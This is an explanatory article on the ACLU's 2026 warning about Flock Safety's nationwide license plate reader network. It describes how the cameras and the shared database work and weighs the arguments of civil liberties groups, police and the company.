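# The ACLU's warning that Flock is building a nationwide AI surveillance network

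## How Flock's cameras and shared database work

In July 2026 Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), warned that the camera company Flock Safety was helping governments log "the comings and goings of every single person in the country". In the Democracy Now! interview *A Company That Trades Privacy for Profit*, Marlow said that Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, and that the pictures of innocent drivers stay for a month or more in a database that the company's police customers share nationwide.

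The phrase "nationwide mass surveillance system" comes from the programme's introduction to the interview, though Marlow also spoke of "mass government surveillance". Atlanta-based Flock makes automatic license plate readers, or ALPRs (the company itself writes LPR), which are cameras with software that turns the plates of passing vehicles into searchable text. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), cites official survey figures in which nearly 22% of all police departments, and every department serving more than a million residents, reported using ALPRs. Most of the argument is about how long the records are kept and who can search them.

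### One car, one camera

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, run 176 Flock cameras, and two residents sued the city over them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled in the case, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, in January 2026. The ruling describes the system stage by stage, based on facts that the two sides largely agreed on.

Each Flock camera sits on a pole beside the road, usually under a solar panel, and photographs vehicles from behind. It works day and night but covers only one direction of travel, so police in Norfolk have put four at some intersections. Flock says its cameras can capture a car traveling at 100 miles an hour from up to 75 feet away.

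Software then picks out the plate in the image and converts its characters to text. It also records the car's make, body type, colour, and distinguishing features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. Flock calls this description the vehicle fingerprint. Unlike a human fingerprint, it can match many subjects, such as silver Toyotas with roof racks, so a search by vehicle fingerprint returns candidates, and the plate is normally needed to tell them apart.

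Each scan combines the image, plate, description, time and place. The camera sends it over the mobile phone network to encrypted servers. With a solar panel and a mobile connection, the camera needs no mains power or data cable, so a crew can install it almost anywhere with sun and a signal.

On the server, software compares the plate with hot lists, which are lists of plates that police are looking for. The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which has 79 Flock cameras, uses two kinds. The first comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's shared index of stolen vehicles, fugitives and missing persons, and from its Florida counterpart. Flock's copy updates through the day, and a plate stays on the list until the agency that entered it removes it. Officers create the second kind by entering plates from current investigations, and those entries expire after 30 days.

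If the plate matches, officers with access to that camera get an alert with the date, time and location. If it doesn't, they get no alert, but the scan stays in the database. Norfolk's police had never searched for the plates of the two residents who sued, except in connection with the lawsuit, but the department's cameras had photographed both residents' cars hundreds of times.

Authorised users can search the stored scans through a web page or a mobile app, by full or partial plate, by vehicle fingerprint, or by both. They can also view everything one camera photographed in a given period. Flock now sells AI tools that accept a description in ordinary language as well. In December 2025, after a shooting at Brown University, police in Providence, Rhode Island, had little more than a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup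 backed by a16z and Tiger* that the police searched 30 days of scans from more than 70 cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month, and got its plate number.

The system can also draw a heat map of where cameras have photographed a vehicle over up to a month. Flock first denied having this feature and then acknowledged it, according to the ACLU's July 2026 article, which the ACLU of Maine republished as *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*.

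An officer has to enter a reason before running a search. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley says officers get a drop-down menu of reasons and a free-text box for a case number, and the search then goes permanently into the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covered. Agencies may, but don't have to, publish figures about their use of Flock on a public web page, which the company calls a transparency portal. Okaloosa's sheriff has so far not set one up.

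Flock's default has been to delete data after 30 days, though in August 2026 the company said it would recommend seven, as Stateline reported in *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). No federal statute deals specifically with police use of ALPRs, so the actual period depends on state law and the customer's contract. Norfolk went from 30 days to 21 when a Virginia statute took effect in July 2025. The period is unusually long in Los Angeles, where the police department's inspector general found an agreement under which Flock "shall retain all data collected for five years", Gioino reports. Once an officer saves a scan as evidence, Flock's deletion schedule no longer applies to it, and Okaloosa keeps such material indefinitely.

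Drivers often mistake Flock's cameras for speed or red-light cameras. A red-light camera photographs a vehicle when its driver breaks the rule, and the photograph supports a fine. Flock's cameras record every passing vehicle, including those whose drivers have broken no rule. The Washington Examiner drew this contrast in *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network*. The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office calls the mix-up the biggest misconception about the system and stresses that its cameras issue no citations. In at least one case elsewhere, police did use a Flock image to write a traffic ticket, but an officer had to decide to do that.

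### Four levels of access

Each police customer has an administrator who decides which other agencies can search its cameras. The choices run from narrow to wide:

- Own cameras only. The agency shares nothing, and only its own authorised users can search its scans.
- One-to-one sharing. The agency opens its cameras to another agency by name. An administrator can also do this in bulk, for example for every agency within ten miles.
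- Statewide lookup. The agency opens its cameras to participating agencies throughout its state.
- National lookup. The agency joins a pool of participating police agencies across the country. Officers can search the pool only for one complete plate number, so a partial plate or a vehicle fingerprint won't work.

Agencies choose whether to join at every level, and they can withdraw. According to the ACLU, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in national lookup.

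Flock Safety says national lookup requires a full plate, but mentions no such requirement for the narrower settings. Gioino writes that officers can search by description across thousands of jurisdictions at once, which national lookup, as Flock defines it, would not permit. If this is right, those searches must use the other settings. Flock mentions no cap on the number of one-to-one arrangements an agency can have.

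Federal agencies and private customers have less access to the shared database. Flock's federal customers include national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases. According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock share data with ICE or federal agencies*, they do not take part in statewide or national lookup, and can enter one-to-one sharing only with communities that have explicitly allowed federal access. A private customer, such as a homeowners' association, can share its scans with the police but cannot search police cameras. Norfolk's police have access to 43 private cameras in addition to their own 176.

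State law can remove a level of sharing. Flock Safety (2026) told Californian agencies that it had disabled national lookup for all of them in March 2025 and had blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with them in June 2025. Under Virginia's 2025 statute, Norfolk can share only with other Virginia agencies.

### The leases and the company

Flock owns the cameras and leases them. As Marlow described its sales pitch to Democracy Now!, Flock offers to rent a police department the cameras, store the data and run the sharing, and the department only has to sign. Langley says the data belong to the customer. Okaloosa's contract includes that term and bars Flock from selling the data, but the Los Angeles inspector general found a contract that lets Flock use material for any purpose.

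Police are Flock's main customers, but its website also lists schools, homeowners' associations, places of worship, shops, hospitals and banks among the industries it serves. Marlow thinks Flock's revenue depends on pooling data, because each additional camera and sharing arrangement makes the product more valuable to everyone who rents it.

Langley, an electrical engineer, founded Flock in 2017 with Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of break-ins around Atlanta. They built a prototype in three weeks at Langley's kitchen table. Flock sold first to homeowners' associations, which still accounted for over 40% of its business after four years. Police contracts have since overtaken them. By March 2025 the company had raised about $950 million and investors valued it at $7.5 billion. In April 2026 Flock told Fortune that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Gioino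 puts the total raised at $1.2 billion, which does not quite match the earlier sum. More than half of new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, such as drones, video cameras and gunshot detectors. Growth in 2026 fell short of the company's expectations. On 2 December it cut 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, as ABC News reported in *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

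### How large the network is

Published counts disagree, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 law enforcement agencies in 49 states | July 2026 | Democracy Now! |
| More than 5,000 communities in 49 states | August 2026 | Gioino |
| More than 6,000 municipalities and over 120,000 active cameras in 49 states | August 2026 | Washington Examiner, from the company |
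| 7,000 agencies and organisations with access to shared data | No date given | ACLU |
| Over 137,000 ALPRs of all makes, more than 80% of them attributed to Flock | End of August 2026 | Congressional Research Service, from a crowdsourced map |

The counts differ partly because municipalities and police agencies are different units. West Hollywood, for example, has a Flock contract but no police department of its own, since the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department polices the city, so it adds only to the count of municipalities. The figure of 7,000 also includes "organisations", a less specific term. Gioino's figure of 5,000 communities and the company's figure of 6,000 municipalities, both from August, are harder to reconcile, though the lower number may be out of date.

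The map comes from volunteers and includes cameras from Flock's competitors, such as Motorola Solutions and Axon. Eighty per cent of 137,000 is about 110,000, so the volunteers' count is within about a tenth of the company's own. The two counts agree fairly well given how differently they were made, but the map can overcount or undercount Flock cameras. Krumrey (2026) reported in *Cameras in downtown Juneau parking garages aren't Flock-branded* that five mapped cameras in Juneau, Alaska, were city-owned devices in parking garages and not Flock-branded. Volunteers can also miss cameras, such as the Flock units reported in July 2026 to be inside the backs of roadside speed displays, where few passers-by would spot them.

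Flock cameras are now in all 50 states. The earlier figure of 49 excluded Alaska, but cameras had gone up in Anchorage by early October 2026.

Flock says its cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month. Spread over 120,000 cameras, that is about 167,000 scans per camera per month, or roughly 5,500 a day. On average, each camera records a vehicle every 16 seconds, day and night. The real rate may well be higher, since the 20 billion figure seems to date from 2024, when the network was smaller.

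If the US has 280 million registered vehicles, a round figure rather than an official count, 20 billion scans a month is an average of about 70 per vehicle, or a little over two a day.

Few drivers match that average. A car that never leaves a county without cameras is never scanned, while a commuter who passes two cameras each way collects 80 scans in 20 working days. In the Norfolk case, the city's cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times in four and a half months and the other's about 325 times, or roughly 105 and 72 times a month. Those counts exclude every camera outside the city's own system.

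The plaintiffs argued before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia that these numbers were too low, because they included only complete plate reads. The city argued that they were too high, because one camera sometimes photographs the same car twice within seconds. If the city is right, the 20 billion scans also include duplicates and overstate how often cars passed a camera. The scans also left gaps in the record of the plaintiffs' movements. On days when the cameras photographed the plaintiffs' cars more than once, the photographs with a full plate match were on average 3.5 miles apart for one driver and 2.5 for the other, with about 45 to 50 minutes between them.

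## The ACLU's case against the network

The ACLU set out its warning in the summer of 2026. In June it launched a campaign called "Get the Flock Out". On 2 July Marlow and Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the ACLU, published the article in which they accuse Flock of lying to its customers. Marlow gave his interview to Democracy Now! on 21 July.

### Who said what

The ACLU writes on its campaign page, *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, that companies like Flock "are quietly trying to build a nationwide mass surveillance system". The broadcaster went slightly further, reporting accusations that Flock's database had already created one. The ACLU had made that stronger claim at least three years before the July warning, in its February 2023 article *How to Pump the Brakes*, which called Flock the first company to turn its customers' cameras into such a system.

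The broadcast's introduction credits Marlow with saying that Flock's data "can be sold to third parties" or shared with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but he said neither in the interview. He told Democracy Now! that Flock denying it sells data is like Ford denying it sells steering wheels, because the data are part of the product. The comparison is about what Flock's customers pay for, and it would hold even if Flock never sold data to anyone else. The presenter, Amy Goodman, raised ICE and described the AI that catalogues each vehicle. Marlow didn't mention AI in the interview.

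Marlow's most quoted line, about recording "every single person in the country", is an exaggeration, because the cameras record vehicles and some vehicles never pass one. His written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September, *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), gives a more careful number. It divides Flock's 20 billion monthly scans by the US population and gets an average of about 57 scans per person a month.

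### The argument step by step

Marlow had only a few minutes on air. Put together from his testimony and the ACLU's longer articles, the argument in its strongest form runs like this:

1. Flock's cameras record every vehicle that passes, although the police suspect almost none of the drivers of anything.
2. Flock stores the records centrally, so an officer in one town can look for a car in thousands of others.
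3. AI finds patterns in a mass of records that no human staff could read, such as where a driver worships, sees a doctor or goes to political meetings.
4. Flock's investors earn more when the company collects and shares more, so it will keep pushing for both.
5. Few laws restrain the police or the company.
6. Uses will therefore spread well beyond the crimes that justified the cameras.
7. People who know this will start to avoid lawful activities that they would rather keep private.
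8. A free country should not log the movements of people it doesn't suspect, so the network should go.

Only the last of these is purely a value judgement. The rest are factual claims, some much easier to check than others.

The ACLU's claims about universal recording and central storage are the easiest to establish, and Flock's own descriptions of its product largely confirm both. The main qualification is that agencies choose whether to join the national pool. In 2023, the ACLU argued that this pool made Flock different from "targeted" readers, which it described as checking plates against local hot lists and discarding the record if nothing matches.

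The claim about AI is too broad, because once software has turned plates into text, an ordinary database can find one known plate among billions of records. AI matters more when the police have no plate to start from, or when they want to know a driver's habits. The examples in Marlow's testimony are of this kind. He invited the senators to imagine someone asking the system which ten vehicles at a political event for Josh Hawley or Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's two leading members, were most likely to be involved in something suspicious. He said the AI "will gladly oblige", but the example doesn't show whether any product on sale would do so.

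Marlow told Democracy Now! that there is a "direct correlation" between more surveillance and more profit. Flock does have that incentive, but it doesn't always act on it. In August, for instance, it recommended a seven-day retention period, which would reduce the amount of data stored. Flock also has reasons to collect less data, because customers are threatening to leave.

Four years earlier, Stanley (2022) raised a more specific worry about money in *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*. He asked what future managers would do if growth stopped while saleable data left the database every 30 days. The layoffs of December 2026 made that question less hypothetical, though it is still only a question. Okaloosa's contract rules out selling the data, but the looser terms in Los Angeles suggest that not every customer has the same protection.

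Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee, supports the ACLU's view of the law. In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, he wrote that Congress has made no rules for the data from these networks and that, in practice, only one company's internal policies protect drivers. That describes Congress fairly but leaves out state laws, so how much legal protection drivers have depends on where they live. Virginia limits how long police can keep scans and whom they can share them with. New Hampshire requires police to delete, within three minutes, any scan that doesn't match a hot list.

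The prediction that uses will spread carries much of the weight. Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, put it as a rule: mass surveillance "always expands beyond the uses for which it is initially justified". Some of his evidence concerns police finding new purposes for existing records. Local officers had run searches for ICE, and an officer in Texas had searched nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The rest concerns new products that Flock had launched or announced:

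- a link to commercial data brokers, so that police could "jump from LPR to person"
- live video and 15-second clips from cameras that had taken only still pictures
- a network through which businesses could share hot lists with one another
- software that flags vehicles to the police because their movements look suspicious

This is good evidence that uses have spread, but not that they always do. In 2021, three of the ACLU's California affiliates and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the Marin County sheriff for sharing plate data with ICE and other agencies outside the state. The sheriff settled in 2022 and agreed to stop, in terms that also bind later sheriffs. Flock also reduced sharing when it removed Californian agencies from national lookup. Law can evidently reverse the spread of uses, which supports the argument for strict limits at least as much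 as the argument for removal.

Marlow called the chilling effect the most worrying harm. He described a man with a drinking problem who wants to attend a Tuesday evening Alcoholics Anonymous meeting at a church, but stays at home because he knows that plate readers could reveal the habit and fears that his insurers might find out. The example shows why "nothing to hide" is a weak reply, because the man has done nothing wrong and still has something to hide. But it is thin evidence, since it is invented and requires police records to reach insurers somehow. The comparisons with East Germany, China and North Korea concern states that differ from the US in much more than their cameras. Stanley cites more direct evidence, an abortion rights group's report of "overwhelming fear" among callers to its hotline that the state was tracking them, though this doesn't show how many people changed what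 they did.

The ACLU's argument also rests on a value judgement, which it stated in 2023 as "the government should not be tracking us unless it has individualized suspicion". Someone could accept every factual claim in the argument and still want the cameras if they solved enough murders, or think the fears about ICE and insurers overblown and still object to a government log of where everybody drove. Evidence about crime and misuse can change how much someone gives up by holding either position, but it can't settle how much privacy is worth.

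### Oshkosh and the charge of dishonesty

Most of this argument would apply to any company with a network like Flock's, and the ACLU says competitors such as Axon and Motorola Solutions have the same problems. The accusation of lying is specific to Flock, and it matters because councils often have to rely on the company's account of what the system does.

The leading example comes from Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in April 2026. In the July article, Marlow and Stanley recount that a council member asked whether Flock's system made heat maps that could reveal where a vehicle had driven over time. Flock's chief information security officer, who was present, answered that it did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". The council approved the contract that evening. The next morning the city learned that the answer was wrong, and the council met again that day and revoked its approval.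 The mayor, Matt Mugerauer, said he did not want to work with companies that give bad information.

Flock then acknowledged the heat map. According to Marlow and Stanley, the company called the matter "one small misconception" and "a minor nuance", and complained that the city had not given it a chance to explain.

The word "nuance" refers to a distinction, since the map plots separate photographs of a car, not a continuous track, and doesn't identify the driver. But the council member had asked about a vehicle's movements over time, and a map of a month's sightings fairly fits that description. So the answer was false on the point the council cared about. It may not have been a lie, because the senior security officer may not have known, or thought through, what the product could do, though that isn't much more reassuring for a council about to sign.

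Marlow and Stanley argue that Oshkosh was part of a pattern. The police chief of Loveland, Colorado, was worried about federal access to the town's scans. Flock told him that federal agencies no longer had access, and Langley told the press that the company had no federal contracts. Flock later admitted to pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security. Langley conceded that "we clearly communicated poorly" and that public statements were "inadvertently" inaccurate.

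The ACLU is campaigning against Flock and chose these cases, so a complaint from a former customer in law enforcement is useful. Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, told the Senate subcommittee that he had asked Flock about images in which people were plainly visible. Figueroa (2026) reports in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* that the company told Teeple the resolution was too low to recognise anyone, though he could recognise people in the pictures he was looking at. He let the contract end and spoke of "disinformation" and "dishonesty". Flock did not respond to Figueroa's request for comment. Its chief executive has accused critics in general of wanting to "normalize lawlessness", a remark that Stanley called demagogic.

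These cases establish that Flock gave several public officials wrong answers to specific questions, but not that it did so intentionally. A handful of disputes among thousands of customers also can't show how often this happens. Still, the cases give councils a reason to ask for a demonstration or a contract term rather than accept an assurance.

### Who bears the burden

The ACLU also argues that the network harms some groups more than others. Stanley wrote in 2022 that when a false alarm sends officers after a car, Black people and members of other vulnerable groups are in the most danger, because even a casual encounter with the police can turn deadly for them. In 2023 the ACLU also asked that police not concentrate the cameras in low-income communities and communities of colour.

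Where cameras are placed could burden some drivers more than others, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. A driver who passes ten cameras a day has five times as many chances of a false alert as a driver who passes two. If the drivers who pass ten are mostly Black, most of the people officers stop by mistake will also be Black, whether or not anyone in the police department intended it.

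Counting stops or citations by race is the obvious way to test this, but it is easy to read too much into the counts. In a hypothetical city where Black people are a quarter of the residents and receive half of the citations that begin with a plate reader, they receive three times as many per person as everyone else. With a couple of hundred citations, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

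The numbers still wouldn't show what caused the gap. The police might have put more cameras in Black neighbourhoods. The hot lists might include more plates from those neighbourhoods, perhaps because of earlier policing there. Or officers might stop drivers of all races after an alert but ticket Black drivers more often. Comparing against the resident population is also imprecise, since traffic includes commuters from elsewhere and excludes residents who don't drive.

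To separate these explanations, a researcher would need the racial make-up of drivers at each stage, from passing a camera to triggering an alert, being pulled over and getting a ticket. Comparing these figures with citations that police issued without cameras would also help. If the gap is just as wide without them, the cameras are reproducing an existing disparity, but if it is wider with them, the cameras are probably making it worse. Either way, a disparity in outcomes is a reason to review camera locations and hot lists, even for a city that has no objection to the network itself.

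### From limits to a ban

The ACLU at first sought limits on license plate readers rather than their removal. In the summer of 2012, its affiliates in 38 states and Washington, D.C. sent government agencies nearly 600 requests for records about the devices. About half of the agencies replied, producing 26,000 pages, according to a press release from the ACLU of Minnesota. The ACLU's *You Are Being Tracked* (2013) drew on these records to describe how police were using the readers to record people's movements. In an article about the report, the ACLU wrote that simple rules, above all on how long police keep the data, would do much to make plate readers "a legitimate law enforcement tool". The Minnesota affiliate also backed statewide regulation in 2015, according to its *Legislative Data Practices Commission Testimony* (2025).

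Stanley's 2022 white paper turned to Flock, which was then photographing more than a billion vehicles a month in 1,400 cities. He still held that license plate readers would pose few risks if they only checked plates against sound hot lists, but the central database alarmed him.

The 2023 article told readers to oppose Flock and similar systems "full stop", but it also accepted plate readers, with safeguards, for finding stolen cars, for AMBER Alerts (public bulletins about abducted children) and for collecting tolls. In August 2025 Stanley was still asking legislatures for strong protections, and in February 2026 the ACLU published a model bill to regulate plate readers.

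Three months later, on 20 May 2026, the ACLU went further and sent a House committee its *Letter to Congress in Support of Amendment to Ban Automatic License Plate Readers* (2026). The letter backed an amendment to the federal highway bill that would let states and cities use the readers only for tolls. Unlike the 2023 article, it made no exception for finding stolen cars or abducted children.

The practical advice that followed in June is more flexible. In *How to Fight Deployment of Flock and Other Mass Surveillance License Plate Readers*, Marlow and Stanley (2026) tell residents to get contracts cancelled if they can and, if not, to press for limits on how long police keep the data, whom they share it with and what they use it for. The model bills are meant for places that insist on having cameras. According to the ACLU's summary of his September testimony, Marlow told the senators that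 the best protection for privacy is to ban plate readers altogether.

The ACLU's position changed partly because Flock's monthly count grew roughly twentyfold between the white paper and the testimony, and partly because the immigration searches bore out an old warning. But if police delete every unmatched scan within three minutes, as in New Hampshire, no history of innocent people's movements builds up for anyone to pool, search or analyse, and most of the eight steps lose their force. Having earlier accepted readers with such limits, the ACLU has to base its case for banning them on doubt that legislatures will pass limits that strict, doubt that police will obey them, or the remaining risk of false alerts.

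The ACLU doubts voluntary limits. When Flock announced changes in August, the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) acknowledged that one of them might be an improvement but dismissed most of the others as public relations. This criticism is a reason to distrust a company's promises, but a weaker reason to doubt a statute with penalties.

### Allies with different aims

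Marlow told Democracy Now! that libertarians, conservatives, MAGA supporters and progressives all object to Flock. These groups don't want the same thing, but at the Senate hearing he described people seeking abortions and gun owners as "part of the same community" when it comes to mass surveillance.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, is closest to the ACLU's present position. EPIC (2026) was among more than 40 organisations that supported the tolls-only amendment proposed by Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat. EFF mainly objects to searches without a warrant. EFF (2026) calls the shared databases "ripe for abuse", and with the ACLU of Northern California it is suing San Jose over police searches of stored scans.

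The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents the Norfolk plaintiffs, is as critical of Flock's promises as the ACLU. Its lawyer Robert Frommer called the August changes "window dressing" in an Institute for Justice statement (2026). But the firm's legislative counsel, Alasdair Whitney, told senators, "We're not asking for you to turn the cameras off," according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). He called a warrant requirement "the bare minimum".

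Under a warrant rule, unlike a ban, the cameras would keep photographing every car, but police would need a judge's approval to search most of the stored history. That would satisfy someone who objects to officers looking through the records of people they have no grounds to suspect, but not Marlow, who objects to the government having the records at all.

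## The case made by Flock and the police

Ten police organisations answered the critics on 25 August 2026 in the National Sheriffs' Association's *Joint Statement on Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology*. The signatories include associations of big-city police chiefs, county sheriffs and narcotics officers. They argue that every minute matters when a child is missing or a violent offender is on the road, and that a plate reader can give investigators a lead in seconds. They say that a match is a lead an officer must verify, and that anyone who abuses the system should face consequences.

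### A public plate and a single photograph

The defence starts from the purpose of a license plate, which the law requires drivers to display so that other people can identify the car. An officer at the kerb may read every passing plate and check it against a list of stolen cars, without suspecting any of the drivers. On this view, a camera does the same job faster and around the clock. Courts have long held that drivers on a public road have no reasonable expectation of privacy, as Gioino notes, though lawyers now dispute how far that principle extends.

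Flock also says that its cameras record a moment and don't follow anyone. "It's a static picture of a car," chief executive Garrett Langley told a Los Angeles television station. Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) stresses the judge's finding in the Norfolk case that a limited number of photographs did not "track" all of a person's movements.

The police organisations add that plate readers photograph cars, not people, and don't take video. That is true of a basic plate reader, but Flock has also offered live video and short clips, and the sheriff of Pinal County could recognise people in his department's images.

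At a legislative hearing in September 2026, Danny Carroll, a Kentucky state senator and former police officer, asked what the difference was between an officer following a car and following it with cameras, according to WVXU's *Amid backlash, Kentucky lawmakers signal support for more Flock camera regulations*. He was talking about real-time surveillance, where the comparison works better than it does for stored scans. An officer has to pick a car before following it, but stored scans let police pick a car today and look up where it was three weeks ago, when nobody had a reason to follow it. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project makes this objection in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), saying that police can now "go back and look at where any of us was".

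### Local control

Langley responds to worries about the stored scans by saying that the customer owns them and decides who may see them. He also thinks Flock improved on earlier practices. He told Feder (2026), in *Flock CEO Claims Its Cameras Aren't a Constitutional Violation*, that companies used to keep plate data forever and that data from repossession trucks ended up with insurers. Flock set a default retention period of 30 days and promised not to sell the data.

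Flock also logs every search. Flock Safety says the law doesn't require this in most places and that some competitors don't do it. Older police methods often left no record, so a detective could drive past an ex-wife's house every evening without leaving any trace in police files. Looking up her plate in Flock records the detective's name, the time and a stated reason, though this helps only if somebody reads the log.

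Langley's main argument is that elected councils choose the system and can drop it. He told Feder that the mayor and council of Plymouth, where Feder lives, should decide, because residents elect them to make difficult trade-offs. A town could use the cameras only for alerts about missing children and older people and store nothing, which Langley thought would give the town "about 50% of the value of the system".

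That concession rests on his own estimate, but if it's roughly right, a rule like New Hampshire's would still leave police with half of what they pay for.

Langley also said that cutting retention from 30 days to 14 would mean 30% fewer solved crimes, or about 300,000 a year. He gave Feder no evidence for this, and about two weeks later Flock recommended seven days. The company explained that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week over 90% of the time. It's hard to believe that Flock would have recommended seven days if it expected hundreds of thousands of crimes to go unsolved as a result. Still, both statements could be true, because the 90% figure leaves out full-plate searches and a few late searches might solve many cases.

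Councils can also be less free to end a contract than Langley suggests. West Hollywood renewed its contract despite angry public meetings. Peter Jackson, a lawyer Gioino interviewed, suggested that council members may have hesitated to remove a tool the county sheriff's office had come to rely on.

The last part of the defence is that police must share records across city limits because criminals cross them. Flock Safety's examples include a $12 million jewellery theft from a Denver mall and a child sex trafficking investigation by police in Taylor, Michigan, and federal agents that led to seven arrests. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't establish whether investigators would have failed without the cameras. The general point is still sound, since a car stolen in one suburb may well be in another by the time its owner notices.

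Sharing scans, however, weakens the argument from local democracy. A driver from the next town has no vote on the council that put up the camera, and neither town's voters can remove a sheriff three states away who searches the camera's scans. Each council can refuse to share, but once it agrees, officers elsewhere decide which drivers to look up.

### Langley's argument for neutrality

Langley applies the same reasoning to immigration enforcement. In a June 2026 podcast that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that "the company has no opinion on this". He argued that if Texas wants to enforce immigration law, it might use Flock, but it will enforce the law whether or not Flock exists, and that this is the state's choice. He admitted that this was hard for employees who dislike a law their technology helps enforce.

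There is a good argument that Flock shouldn't choose which laws the police may enforce, and people who distrust the company have a particular reason to accept it. If Flock blocked immigration searches in Texas, an executive in Atlanta would be overruling officials Texans elected, and Texans couldn't vote him out. A later chief executive with different politics could use the same power to block searches that today's critics would want.

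But cities can choose only from the settings Flock designs. An Illinois law that came into force in 2024 bars out-of-state agencies from searching the state's cameras to investigate immigration offences, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock first made outside agencies declare in its software that they would comply, but some still searched for prohibited reasons. In June 2025 Flock made the law harder to break by adding a filter that excludes searches whose stated reason contains suspect terms.

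Elsewhere, a city that wanted to share scans for murder cases but not immigration cases had to wait for a similar tool. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Flock would let every customer choose the types of offence for which outside agencies can search that customer's data. Without this setting, a city making "a local decision" can choose whether to share with another police force, but has little control over what that force's officers then look for.

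Flock takes credit for other decisions about its product, such as making the search log permanent, deleting scans by default and requiring a full plate for national lookup. According to Gioino's *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (2026), Langley's founding promise was a network of pooled camera data that could help solve any department's cases. That aim gives Flock an interest in how widely its customers share data. Flock also chose to enter into some dealings with federal agencies, including the pilot projects that Langley acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025).

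Sources at Flock and the data company Palantir told 404 Media that their companies talk about democracy to escape responsibility, according to *How Surveillance Firms Use 'Democracy' As a Cover for Serving ICE*. The article also argues that the federal government has changed greatly from one administration to the next. If a council agreed to share its scans under one president, the same arrangement may serve quite different purposes under another.

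Langley can reasonably leave decisions about lawful uses to elected officials, but only if Flock's settings let them enforce those decisions. When the television station 9News asked him about controlling how police use the data, he answered, "I don't think its my job to", according to Notebookcheck. He said he would report misuse to the appropriate officials, but Notebookcheck points out that these might well be the department responsible for it.

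### The search for the Brown University gunman

Flock presents the search for the Brown University gunman as an example of its product working as intended. On 13 December 2025 Claudio Neves Valente killed two students in Providence and wounded nine others. Two days later he killed a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor. O'Brien (2025), in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, describes how Neves Valente avoided the police at first by leaving the campus on foot, wearing a medical mask, using a phone that was hard to trace and switching the plates on his rental cars.

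The police had video of a suspect but no car to look for. On 15 December a man known publicly as John posted the tip about the grey Nissan on the website Reddit and suggested that it might be a rental. Investigators learned of the post a day or two later. NHPR's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* (2025) sets out what they did next:

1. They went back through their surveillance video and found the Nissan.
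2. They asked John to come forward, and he described the man and the car.
3. They searched the city's plate readers and got the plate number.
4. They traced the plate to an Alamo rental office in Boston, whose records gave them the driver's name.

They found Neves Valente dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire on 18 December.

The police used Flock's cameras to get from a description of the car to its plate number, then used rental records to identify the gunman. The cameras were of little use without John, because the police didn't know which of Providence's many cars to look for. Langley himself told O'Brien that a Flock camera wouldn't have detected the gunman walking past.

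Once the police had the tip, another method might have worked, such as looking for a legible plate in private video or asking rental companies about grey Nissans with Florida plates. Either would probably have taken longer, and with a killer apparently at large, even a day's delay could have been serious. The speed of the search saved nobody, because the professor was already dead before investigators knew about the car, and Neves Valente had probably killed himself days before they found him. The police could not have known that when they ran the search.

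The case is good evidence for keeping some scans of drivers whom nobody suspects. New Hampshire's police had no images of the car because of that state's deletion rule, and the same rule in Providence would have left nothing to search. But the case does little to justify keeping scans for 30 days. One of the Providence images was taken on 12 December, less than a week before the search, so the police would still have had a photograph of the car under a seven-day limit. They also didn't need a national pool of scans to get the plate, since the city's own cameras had recorded it.

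Kade Crockford, technology director of the ACLU of Massachusetts, accepted part of the argument, saying in CBS News' *Controversial technology helped investigators track gunman* that plate readers can play "a valid and important role" in targeted investigations. Crockford still objected to the shared database.

### Kentucky and the police chiefs

At the Kentucky hearing, police and a Flock executive cited a more recent case, the arrest of two teenagers over the killing of Dannady Greene, a student shot at her bus stop in the Louisville area. WVXU reports that the cameras led to the arrests but doesn't report what they recorded or what other evidence detectives had, so it's impossible to judge whether police could have found the suspects without the cameras. Jason Nemes, a Republican leader in the Kentucky House, praised the cameras' part in the case but thought police should need a warrant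 to search them, except in emergencies.

The executive was Kevin Kane, Flock's director of government relations. He told the committee that Flock doesn't use facial recognition, that customers decide what they share and that the company had added auditing tools. T.J. Roberts, a Republican representative, replied that Flock holds patents for facial recognition. When Roberts and a Democratic colleague, Nima Kulkarni, pressed Kane on whether the company would obey new limits, he answered, "We follow what the law says."

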